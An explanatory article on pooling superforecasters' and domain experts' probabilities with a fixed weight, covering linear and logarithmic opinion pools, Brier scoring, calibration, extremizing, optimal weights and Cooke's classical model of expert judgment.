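# Combining expert and forecaster probabilities with a fixed weight on superforecasters

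## The method and its parts

A fixed-weight rule combines superforecasters' and domain experts' probabilities for the same event into a single number, using weights chosen in advance. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of accuracy on short-run forecasting questions, while domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject. If the superforecasters say 10%, the experts say 40%, and the weights are 70% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, the combined probability is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

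In general,

$$p = w\,s + (1-w)\,e$$

where s is the superforecasters' estimate, e is the experts' estimate, and w is the fixed weight, a number between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the experts drop out, and at w = 0 the superforecasters do.

How much w matters depends on how far apart the two groups' probabilities are. Raising w by 0.1 moves the combined probability by a tenth of the gap, which is 3 percentage points here. If the groups had said 10% and 12%, changing w from 0 to 1 would move it by only 2 points.

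The decision-maker has to choose w, the weight on superforecasters, before seeing the probabilities. Someone who chooses it after seeing 10% and 40% can get any answer in between, so the result is just a personal opinion. The weight must also be the same for every question. If w is 0.7 for an election, it is 0.7 for a pandemic, even if one suspects that epidemiologists know things about pandemics that forecasters don't. This is an obvious weakness, but it also makes the rule checkable, since one can apply a constant weight to a long list of past questions and see how it would have done.

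### One number for each group

The formula takes one number from each group, so the method first reduces each group's answers to a single estimate, usually the median (the middle answer) and sometimes the mean. It then takes the weighted average of the two estimates.

The choice between median and mean in stage one can change the result a lot. Suppose five superforecasters answer 4%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 65%. Their median is 10%, but their mean is 20% because of the one person at 65%. With the experts still at 40%, the rule gives 19% from the median and 26% from the mean. Getting 26% from the median would require cutting w from 0.7 to about 0.47. Extreme answers tend to distort the mean more for rare events. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when most people answer something near 1%, nearly all the extreme answers are on the high side, and the mean can be several times the median.

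The main argument for the median is this robustness to a few extreme answers. It is less clear that the median is also more accurate. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds little consensus. Some of the studies it covers favour the mean, some favour the median, and one found no significant difference. The oldest is Francis Galton's 1907 study of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, in which the median guess was within nine pounds of the true weight. These comparisons concern point forecasts, which are estimates of single quantities such as a weight or a growth rate, so they apply only loosely to probabilities.

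### Who the superforecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about geopolitical events, months to a year ahead. The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year it named the top 2% of them superforecasters and put them on teams together the next year, according to an accompanying post by AI Impacts. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports 2,800 volunteers and a top 60, which is also about 2%.

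According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project selected forecasters only by their rank at the end of a season, without considering their credentials. A season lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. The group might have been expected to slip back towards the average in the second year, because any top 2% will include some people who were merely lucky. If their accuracy had not lasted, there would be little reason to give superforecasters extra weight on new questions.

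Superforecasters' accuracy may come partly from working in teams. Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that the elite teams outperformed every other group, and that their members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask each other questions. A survey that collects one number from each superforecaster working alone still benefits from the selection of skilled forecasters, but it may lose some of the benefit of teamwork.

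The superforecasters' record covers questions that resolved within about a year, most of them geopolitical. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger gives this record as the reason one might trust superforecasters. He also gives the opposing argument that, in a fast-changing field, accuracy in ordinary times may matter less than knowledge of the frontier. He adds that there is very little research on whether anybody forecasts rare events well. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser for the claim that nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short ranges can also do so over long ones. There is therefore a body of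 evidence for using a w of 0.7 on next year's elections, but using it on an event eighty years away involves a good deal of extrapolation.

### Who the experts are

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the question's subject, whatever their forecasting record. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish experts, who are identified by their résumés, from skilled forecasters, who are identified by tracking their accuracy. The résumé markers they list include education, field of study, professional activities, publications and media appearances. They consider it an open empirical question whether people with those markers forecast better. They sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five families, ranked roughly by how closely each correlates with accuracy, and place expertise last.

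Under this definition, an expert on nuclear weapons is a layperson on pandemics, so the people behind e change with the subject, while the people behind s may stay the same. A single w then has to reflect the superforecasters' merits relative to several professions. The groups can also overlap. A virologist can be a superforecaster, for example, and whoever runs the survey has to decide in which group to count such a person.

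### Two meanings of "unweighted"

The natural alternative to a fixed weight is an unweighted average. There are two kinds, and they can give quite different results.

Suppose 80 superforecasters and 20 experts take part, with group means of 10% and 40%. If every person counts equally, the average of all hundred answers is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The superforecasters then have a weight of 80%, their share of the participants, even though nobody chose that weight. If each group counts equally instead, the superforecasters' weight is 50% and the answer is 25%.

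| Rule | Weight on superforecasters as a group | Weight on each superforecaster | Weight on each expert | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 80% | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Fixed weight, w = 0.7 | 70% | 0.875% | 1.5% | 19% |
| One vote per group | 50% | 0.625% | 2.5% | 25% |

Compared with one vote per person, then, a w of 0.7 shifts weight towards the experts, because each expert counts about 1.7 times as much as each superforecaster. Compared with one vote per group, it shifts weight towards the superforecasters. If the attendance were reversed, with 20 superforecasters and 80 experts, one vote per person would give 34%, even though neither group's probabilities had changed. A report that a weighted average "beat the unweighted average" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unweighted average was used and how many people from each group took part.

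Medians make the hidden weight harder to see. If all twenty experts answered higher than all eighty superforecasters, the median of the hundred answers would lie between the 50th and 51st lowest, both of which would come from superforecasters. Including the experts would raise the median within the superforecasters' range, but by the same amount whether they said 40% or 90%. Under the two-stage rule, how high the experts answered would affect the result, because their own median enters the formula separately.

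### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for comparing the accuracy of different ways of combining forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The combined forecast of 19% scores 0.19² = 0.036 if the event does not happen and (1 − 0.19)² = 0.656 if it does. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

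Squaring the difference has a useful property. If the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

No forecaster can avoid the last term, and the rest is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they believe. The formula also shows why it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from fair ones. If the true probability is 20%, the unavoidable part is 0.16. The superforecasters' 10% adds only 0.01 to that and the experts' 40% adds 0.04, while chance can change either group's score on a single question by much more.

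Published scores come on two scales. Atanasov and Himmelstein use twice the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Halving their scores makes them comparable with scores on the simpler scale, which is the squared difference itself.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average frequency on every question can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

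### The linear opinion pool

The fixed-weight rule is not an established method with a name of its own. It is the smallest case of a very general one, the linear opinion pool, which statisticians usually trace to Mervyn Stone's 1961 paper *The Opinion Pool*. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, give the standard form. Each of n people reports a probability for each possible outcome, and the pool is the weighted sum

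$$T(f_1,\dots,f_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i$$

where every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to one. With n = 2, and a group estimate in place of each person's opinion, this is the rule above. Carvalho and Larson describe the user of such a pool as a decision maker who thinks it inappropriate to bring in a personal judgment about the outcomes. That fits the fixed-weight rule well, since the formula has no term for what its user believes.

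Whoever combines the opinions must choose the weights. People have based them on past accuracy and on how close the opinions are to one another, among other things. One can average the probabilities directly, which gives the linear pool, or average on the log-odds scale, which gives the logarithmic pool.

Nobody seems to have published a fixed share for superforecasters as a general rule. The closest example is an estimate of the risk of nuclear war by CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research. Its author gave the weights in a reply to criticism from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, got around 20% of the total weight. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with both superforecasters and experts, got around 2%. Estimates by individuals got a high weighting.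 The author kept the Metaculus and XPT weights low because neither forecast matched the event under study, a conflict with at least 100 nuclear detonations involving the United States or Russia. ALLFED thought Metaculus deserved more. Neither weight applies to superforecasters alone, and both were chosen by judgment for this one question. A fixed w is meant to replace that kind of case-by-case judgment.

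Karger's institute produced the best-known pairs of superforecaster and expert estimates, but in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris he argues against weighting the two groups to get a number in the middle, because both could be wrong in the same direction. The formula can't correct for that. If superforecasters say 10% and experts say 40%, every permitted w gives an answer between those two figures. If the true probability is 3%, even ignoring the experts entirely gives an estimate more than three times the true probability.

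## What linear averaging does to two probabilities

The weighted average lies between the two estimates, a property theorists call boundedness. In *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) give two reasons for wanting it. First, if the groups' estimates are all the evidence one has, that evidence doesn't support a number outside their range. Second, one estimate is often too low and the other too high, so averaging them cancels part of the error. If the true probability were 25%, the superforecasters' 10% and the experts' 40% would each be off by 15 percentage points, while the 19% from a w of 0.7 would be off by only 6.

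They also report a case against linear averaging from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dosage of a drug, and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dosage. Any weighted average leaves the doctor slightly less sure than before, although most people would become more sure. Whether they should depends on what the colleague knows. If both doctors read the same chart, the second opinion adds little, but if the colleague ran a separate test, it adds a lot. An average ignores this difference, which leads to the linear pool's best-known defect.

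### One event at a time

The linear pool's other attraction is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the groups gave to that event. Pooling estimates for a pandemic, for example, doesn't require the groups' estimates for an election. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this eventwise independence. They point out that it lets a panel work through a long list of questions one at a time, and that whoever sets the questions can't change the pooled answer to one of them by adding or removing others.

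Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pools are the only rules with this property, eventwise independence, under two conditions. There must be at least three possible outcomes, and when everyone agrees on all the probabilities, the pool must give those same probabilities.

Under the theorem, the weight must also be the same for every event. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. The superforecasters give them 10%, 30% and 60%, and the experts give them 40%, 30% and 30%. With a w of 0.7 for all three, the pooled probabilities are 19%, 30% and 51%, which add up to 100%. If someone decides that the experts know more about A and uses a w of 0.5 for A alone, A rises to 25% and the total to 106%. Dietrich and List find this restriction unfortunate, since it would be natural to give people more weight within their own field. Keeping w constant is therefore necessary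 for coherence, at least when questions are logically connected, and it also stops the user from cheating. Different weights for an election and a pandemic cause no contradiction unless someone also pools probabilities for combinations of the two, such as the chance of both.

Medians, unlike means, can fail to add up to 100% across all outcomes. In an example from the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. The mean for every outcome is one third, but the median is 25%, so the medians add up to only 75%. A linear pool of two such sets of medians would also total less than 100%.

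### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two distinct, calibrated forecasts is not calibrated unless one of them has all the weight. In general, the average is underconfident.

Suppose that events of some kind happen half the time, and that superforecasters and experts have independent evidence about each one. Each group always says either 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their combined evidence is stronger than either group's alone. Each group's odds are four to one, and these multiply to sixteen to one, so the event happens about 94% of the time. The linear pool gives 80% whatever w is, because it averages two equal numbers. Likewise, when both say 20%, the event happens about 6% of the time, but the pool gives 20%.

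Averaging still helps here. Either group alone has a Brier score of 0.160, the equally weighted pool scores 0.131, and someone who combined the evidence perfectly would score 0.118. Because the pool is underconfident, it misses about a third of the possible improvement.

The general reason takes a little algebra. When a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. If that holds for both s and e, the covariance of the pool p with the outcome is w Var(s) + (1 − w) Var(e). The variance of the pool, however, is

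$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = w\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(e) - w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(s-e)$$

If the pool were calibrated, these two quantities would be equal. They differ by the last term, which is zero only if the groups never disagree or one of them has all the weight. Otherwise, the pooled probabilities vary too little across questions, given how well they track outcomes. For a given amount of disagreement, the shortfall is largest at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.7 it is 84% of that maximum.

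All of this assumes that the groups were calibrated to begin with. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends, roughly speaking, to spread forecasts out. That harms calibrated forecasts but helps overconfident ones, and they think this partly explains why linear pools have done so well in practice. For example, some dilution would help experts who say 95% about things that happen 80% of the time.

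### Extremizing

The usual remedy for underconfidence is extremizing, or pushing the pooled probability back towards 0 or 1, commonly by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example above, 80% is odds of four to one, and squaring them gives the correct odds of sixteen to one. With real data, the best power is less clear. *Aggregating forecasts*, a note on pooling methods, cites a paper by Satopää and colleagues in which it lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921.

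The beta-transformed linear pool makes the linear pool more flexible by passing its result through a curve with two adjustable parameters. When both equal 1, the curve is a straight line and the result is unchanged. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this method to two sources of weather forecasts with weights ω and 1 − ω, the same structure as the fixed-weight rule. The two curve parameters and ω all have to come from training data there, so someone with no record of resolved questions can't fit them.

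How far to extremize depends on how much information the groups share. Dietrich and List imagine a climate panel whose members all say 90%. If each member reached that figure from private evidence, the panel's probability should be above 90%, but if they all interpreted the same evidence, there is no reason to go higher.

Extremizing can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence supports 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%. Extremizing always moves an estimate away from 50%, so it would lower the 25% even in the second case, where it should rise. The error can be very large for rare events. Suppose an event has a background chance of 1 in 1,000, and each group has independently found evidence that raises it to 1%. Together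 the evidence supports about 9%, but squaring the odds gives about 0.01%.

### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

Linear averaging has a different defect when new evidence arrives. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 10% and 40%, and w = 0.7 gave a pooled probability of 19%. Now a report arrives that everyone agrees is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds multiply by four.

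If the groups update first, the superforecasters go from 10% to 30.8% and the experts from 40% to 72.7%, and pooling these gives 43.4%. Pooling first and then updating the 19% on the report gives 48.4%. The opinions, the report and the weight are the same in both cases, so the five-point difference comes entirely from the order of the steps.

The requirement that the order of pooling and updating should make no difference is called external Bayesianity. Elkin and Pettigrew give a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky showing that a linear pool of two opinions can meet this requirement only if one party has all the weight, the two agree on how likely the event is after seeing the evidence, or they agreed beforehand on how likely the evidence was. People who disagree about an event usually disagree about its warning signs too, so in practice the order nearly always matters. Dietrich and List worry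 that somebody could exploit this by choosing when to release information. A more ordinary problem arises if a survey closes in June and something important happens in July. Analysts who adjust the published pool will get a different number from analysts who ask everyone again.

Combined risks cause similar trouble. Suppose both groups think two disasters are unconnected, with the superforecasters giving 10% to each and the experts 40%. The chance of both disasters is then 1% according to the superforecasters and 16% according to the experts, which pool to 5.5%. But the pooled probability of each disaster is 19%, and multiplying 19% by itself gives 3.6%. The pooled probabilities therefore imply that the disasters are linked, although neither group thinks so. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool must preserve every shared judgment of this kind, since some may be accidental. Still, multiplying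 pooled probabilities gives a different result from pooling each group's product.

### The logarithmic pool

The main rival averages on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{1-w}$$

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian because evidence that multiplies both groups' odds by L also multiplies the pooled odds by L^w × L^(1 − w) = L. In the report's example, the pooled probability rises from 16.0% to 43.2% whether the update comes before or after pooling.

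However, averaging log-odds cannot preserve eventwise independence if the probabilities must sum to 100%. For the three experts who each favoured a different outcome, it gives each outcome 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. Rescaling raises each to one third, but then the probability of A depends on whether anybody asked about B and C.

The two pools seldom differ by much for probabilities near the middle, but they do for small ones. Suppose the superforecasters say 0.5% and the experts say 5%, which are odds of 1 to 199 and 1 to 19. At w = 0.5, the linear pool gives 2.75%. The logarithmic pool gives odds of 1 to the square root of 199 × 19, or about 1 to 61.5, which is 1.6%. At w = 0.9, the linear pool gives 0.95% and the logarithmic pool about 0.63%.

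### When one estimate is far lower than the other

The gap widens as the lower estimate falls. Here the experts stay at 5% throughout:

| Superforecasters' estimate | Linear, w = 0.7 | Logarithmic, w = 0.7 | Linear, w = 0.9 | Logarithmic, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.85% | 1.01% | 0.95% | 0.63% |
| 0.05% | 1.54% | 0.20% | 0.55% | 0.08% |
| 0.005% | 1.50% | 0.04% | 0.50% | 0.01% |

The linear columns level off because the term ws becomes negligible, leaving

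$$p \approx (1-w)\,e$$

With w = 0.7 and an expert estimate of 5%, the pooled probability can't fall below 1.5%, however low the superforecasters' estimate is. The higher estimate sets the order of magnitude, and w only scales it down. The experts' estimate contributes more than half of the pooled probability when w is below e/(s + e). With e at 5%, that threshold is 0.91 when s is 0.5% and 0.99 when s is 0.05%.

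A "70% weight on superforecasters" is therefore easy to misread. In percentage points, the pooled probability of 1.85% is closer to the superforecasters' 0.5% than to the experts' 5%. In ratio terms it is closer to the experts' figure, which is 2.7 times the pool, while the pool is 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. With these two probabilities, the pool is closer in ratio to the higher one whichever group gives it. If the superforecasters said 5% and the experts 0.5%, the pool would be 3.65%, and the experts would have little effect on it.

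### Whether that is a fault

Advocates of the geometric mean of odds think it is. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends that method as the default, partly because it handles extreme predictions well. Somebody who says 1 in 20,000 when others would say 1 in 200 presumably has strong reasons. In the table, that hundredfold difference moves the linear pool only from 1.85% to 1.50%, so most of the information in the low estimate is lost. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the problem with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain.

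Another commenter there built a simulation in which extreme forecasts deserve extra weight. The experts all start at a probability of 50% and watch the same evidence, but each stops at a random moment. Those who watch longest know the most and have usually moved furthest from 50%. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

That result seems to depend heavily on the starting point of 50%. If everyone had started at 0.1%, a person who ended at 5% would have moved much further than one who ended at 0.05%, and would probably have seen more evidence. In the essay's example, two experts predict twenty flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The expert with the higher number is the one claiming to know something remarkable. For a disaster that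 has never happened, a very low estimate may reflect deep knowledge, or it may just be where everyone starts.

Another objection in the essay is that log-odds are unbounded. An unreliable source can therefore move an average of log-odds by any amount, while its effect on an average of probabilities is limited. For example, an estimate of exactly zero, given any positive weight, makes the logarithmic pool zero.

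### The weight as a credence

The best defence of the linear pool is that it is correct in one situation. Suppose one group has the right model of the event, the other group's estimate adds nothing useful, and nobody can tell which group is which, even after seeing the numbers. If w is one's degree of belief that the superforecasters have the right model, averaging over the two possibilities gives exactly the fixed-weight formula.

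On this reading, the small-probability effect is not a flaw. If there is a 30% chance that the experts are right about a 5% risk, that possibility alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the combined probability, however confident the superforecasters are. The effect also matters for decisions. A precaution that would save 1,000 lives if the event happened would save 5 lives on average if the superforecasters are right and 50 if the experts are. With credences of 70% and 30%, that is an expected 18.5 lives. The linear pool's 1.85% gives the same answer, while the logarithmic pool's 1.01% gives about 10.

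Treating w as a credence also resolves the puzzle about the two disasters, because if one occurred, that would be a reason to believe the gloomier group about the other. It resolves the puzzle about order too, but only if w changes with the evidence, so a w that stays fixed forever can't be a credence in this sense. In the earlier example, the report fits the experts' view better, and once w drops from 0.7 to about 0.58, both orders give 48.4%.

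*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* reserves the average of probabilities for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and keeps the geometric mean for people's all-things-considered views. The forecasts of superforecasters and experts seem to belong in the second category, because each person has presumably already allowed for the chance of being wrong. Both groups could also be mistaken, as Karger pointed out, so w and 1 − w don't cover all the possibilities if they are read as the probabilities that each group is right. That reading fits best where the disagreement comes down to one big question, such as whether past frequencies are any guide to a new technology. If both groups were instead making noisy guesses at the same underlying log-odds, the logarithmic pool would be the natural choice.

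Philosophers have also tried to justify the linear pool in Bayesian terms. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, shows that it can represent an update on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weights then equal "truth-conduciveness", a quantity from Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns how reliably voters pick the right answer. However, *Support for geometric pooling* (2020) cites an impossibility result for people who start from a common prior (the same probabilities before any evidence). Except in trivial cases, no linear pool that gives everyone positive weight can match what a Bayesian with that prior would conclude from their opinions. For example, when the two groups both said 80%, the linear pool gave 80%, but a Bayesian would have said 94%.

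### Pools and scoring rules

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches every proper scoring rule with a pooling method. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe, as they do under the Brier score.

The construction starts with the difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the penalties are (1 − p)² and p², so the difference is 2p − 1, which is linear in p. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds. The pooled probability is the one whose difference equals the weighted average of the groups' differences. This gives the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score.

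Under its own score, each pool is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expected result of picking a group at random, the superforecasters with probability w, and reporting that group's estimate. If the superforecasters say 10%, the experts say 40% and w is 0.7, the random pick has an expected Brier score of 0.675 if the event happens and 0.055 if it doesn't. The linear pool's 19% scores 0.656 and 0.036, which is better by 0.0189 in both cases. Any other number would improve on the random pick by less than that in at least one case. The pool can still do worse than one group alone, since the experts' 40% would score 0.36 if the event happened. The guarantee also doesn't show which pool gets the better Brier score on real questions, which has to be tested with data.

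In general, the guaranteed improvement is w(1 − w)(s − e)². For estimates of 0.5% and 5%, this is about 0.0004, which is hardly worth having, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a value judgment about how much such differences matter. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are quite different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the Brier score.

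## How the weight can be chosen

The improvement over a random pick, w(1 − w)(s − e)², also leads to a formula for the best weight. On any one question, the pool's Brier score is the weighted average of the two groups' scores minus this improvement. Over a set of resolved questions, the pool's average score is therefore

$$B(w) = w\,B_s + (1-w)\,B_e - w(1-w)\,D$$

where B_s and B_e are the average Brier scores of the superforecasters and the experts, and D is the mean squared gap between their estimates. Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best weight:

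$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_e - B_s}{2D}$$

Two equally accurate groups should each get half the weight. Otherwise, the group with the lower score should get more. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best permitted weight is 0 or 1, respectively.

Suppose the superforecasters score 0.17, the experts score 0.20, and D is 0.04, as it would be if the two groups' probabilities differed by 20 percentage points on every question. The best weight on the superforecasters is then 0.5 + 0.03/0.08 = 0.875.

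| Weight on superforecasters | Pool's Brier score | Excess over the best pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0306 |
| 0.5 | 0.1750 | 0.0056 |
| 0.7 | 0.1706 | 0.0012 |
| 0.875 | 0.1694 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1700 | 0.0006 |

The excess is D(w − w*)², so moderate errors in the weight do little harm. Here, a weight that is off by 0.1 gives an excess of 0.0004, and one that is off by 0.4 gives sixteen times as much. The table also shows that the experts contribute little in this example. Ignoring them entirely gives an excess of only 0.0006, which is less than the excess from a weight of 0.7.

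### When the better group should get everything

The more accurate group deserves all the weight only if its lead, B_e − B_s, is at least D. To see why, write y for the outcome (1 or 0). A little algebra gives

$$B_e - B_s = D - 2\,\overline{(e-s)(y-s)}$$

where the bar means an average over questions. The product under the bar is positive when the experts differ from the superforecasters in the direction of what actually happened. If the experts' disagreements are pure noise, the product averages zero, the lead equals D, and the experts should be dropped. If their disagreements tend to point the right way, the lead is smaller than D and they deserve some weight, even though they are less accurate overall. In the example the product averages 0.005, and dividing that by D gives the experts' best weight, 0.125.

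Knowing which group is more accurate is therefore not enough to set w. If superforecasters lead by 0.03, the best weight on them is 1 when D is 0.03 and 0.75 when D is 0.06.

Under the formula, a weight of 70% is best when the superforecasters' lead is 40% of D. It beats equal weights when the lead is more than 20% of D, and it beats the superforecasters alone when the lead is less than 70% of D. If D is 0.04, it beats both for any lead between 0.008 and 0.028. That range is fairly wide, so 70% is a sensible choice for someone who thinks superforecasters are somewhat better but doesn't know by how much.

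### Setting the weight in practice

The simplest choice is equal weights, which require no track record. The next simplest is to pick a weight by judgment and check it with the formula. If the two groups typically differ by 20 percentage points, someone who proposes a weight of 0.9 is implicitly claiming that the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.032 better than the experts'. That difference can be compared with whatever data exist.

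If both groups have a track record, one can calculate the weight from it. The classic method comes from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. As Wang and colleagues explain, its "optimal" weights minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error, which for two unbiased forecasts is equivalent to using the formula above. Bates and Granger also suggested a simpler version that weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its mean squared error and ignores the correlation between the errors. Later studies found that the simpler version did better, because correlations are hard to estimate.

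That advice comes from forecasts of quantities, and it seems to work poorly for yes-or-no events. In the example, inverse weighting gives the superforecasters a weight of 0.20/(0.17 + 0.20), or 54%, and the pool scores 0.1739, hardly better than with equal weights. The unavoidable part of the Brier score is so large that the ratio of the two scores stays close to one even when one group is clearly better. Some economists raise the errors to a power to make the weights more unequal, but reaching a weight of 0.875 on the superforecasters would require roughly the twelfth power.

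Another approach is to learn weights from each member's contribution. Budescu and Chen's version bases a forecaster's weight on how much worse the crowd scores without that person. This gives more weight to people who know something the others don't, much as the best-weight formula does for groups.

One can also combine judgment with data. Some of the Bayesian methods that Wang and colleagues review start from a prior weight and move towards the estimated one as results come in. A simple version would count a prior weight of 0.7 as equivalent to 100 resolved questions, with the 100 also chosen by judgment. If the weight estimated from 40 new questions were 0.875, the revised weight would be (100 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.875)/140 = 0.75.

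All the data-based methods need scores, and there are none for questions about human extinction. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) handle a lack of scores on similar questions by weighting people on signs of good forecasting, such as the quality of their reasoning, their openness to changing their minds and their prior knowledge. A superforecaster's record on geopolitics is a sign of this kind for a question about biology.

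### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for turning measured performance into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, ice sheets, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Experts answer the questions of interest, whose true answers nobody yet knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. In one calibration question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. For each quantity, experts usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

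The analyst then computes two scores for each expert:

- **Statistical accuracy** is a p-value. It is the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as the observed one if the expert's percentiles were accurate. Someone whose 90% ranges miss seven of ten true answers scores close to zero.
- **Information** measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges.

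An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2. Their products are 0.5 and 0.1, so if both pass the cutoff, the first gets 83% of their combined weight. Accuracy commonly varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor accuracy, and the weights tend to be lopsided.

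Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 32 of the 33 studies. Because scoring the weights on the same questions favours them, Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combinations on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 3.36 in the first test and 1.44 in the second.

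The result held up when Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone on new questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43.

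Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. These tests removed one calibration question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and their weights are proportional to the probability each gave to the tosses so far. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each has half the weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the pool gives the removed toss a 32% chance either way. This seems a sound objection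 to the tests, although the example also shows how much a single observation can move a weight.

### How far Cooke's results apply

The best-supported finding in these studies is that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among each panel's members 1,000 times per study. If differences in performance were just luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas luck would have produced two or three such studies.

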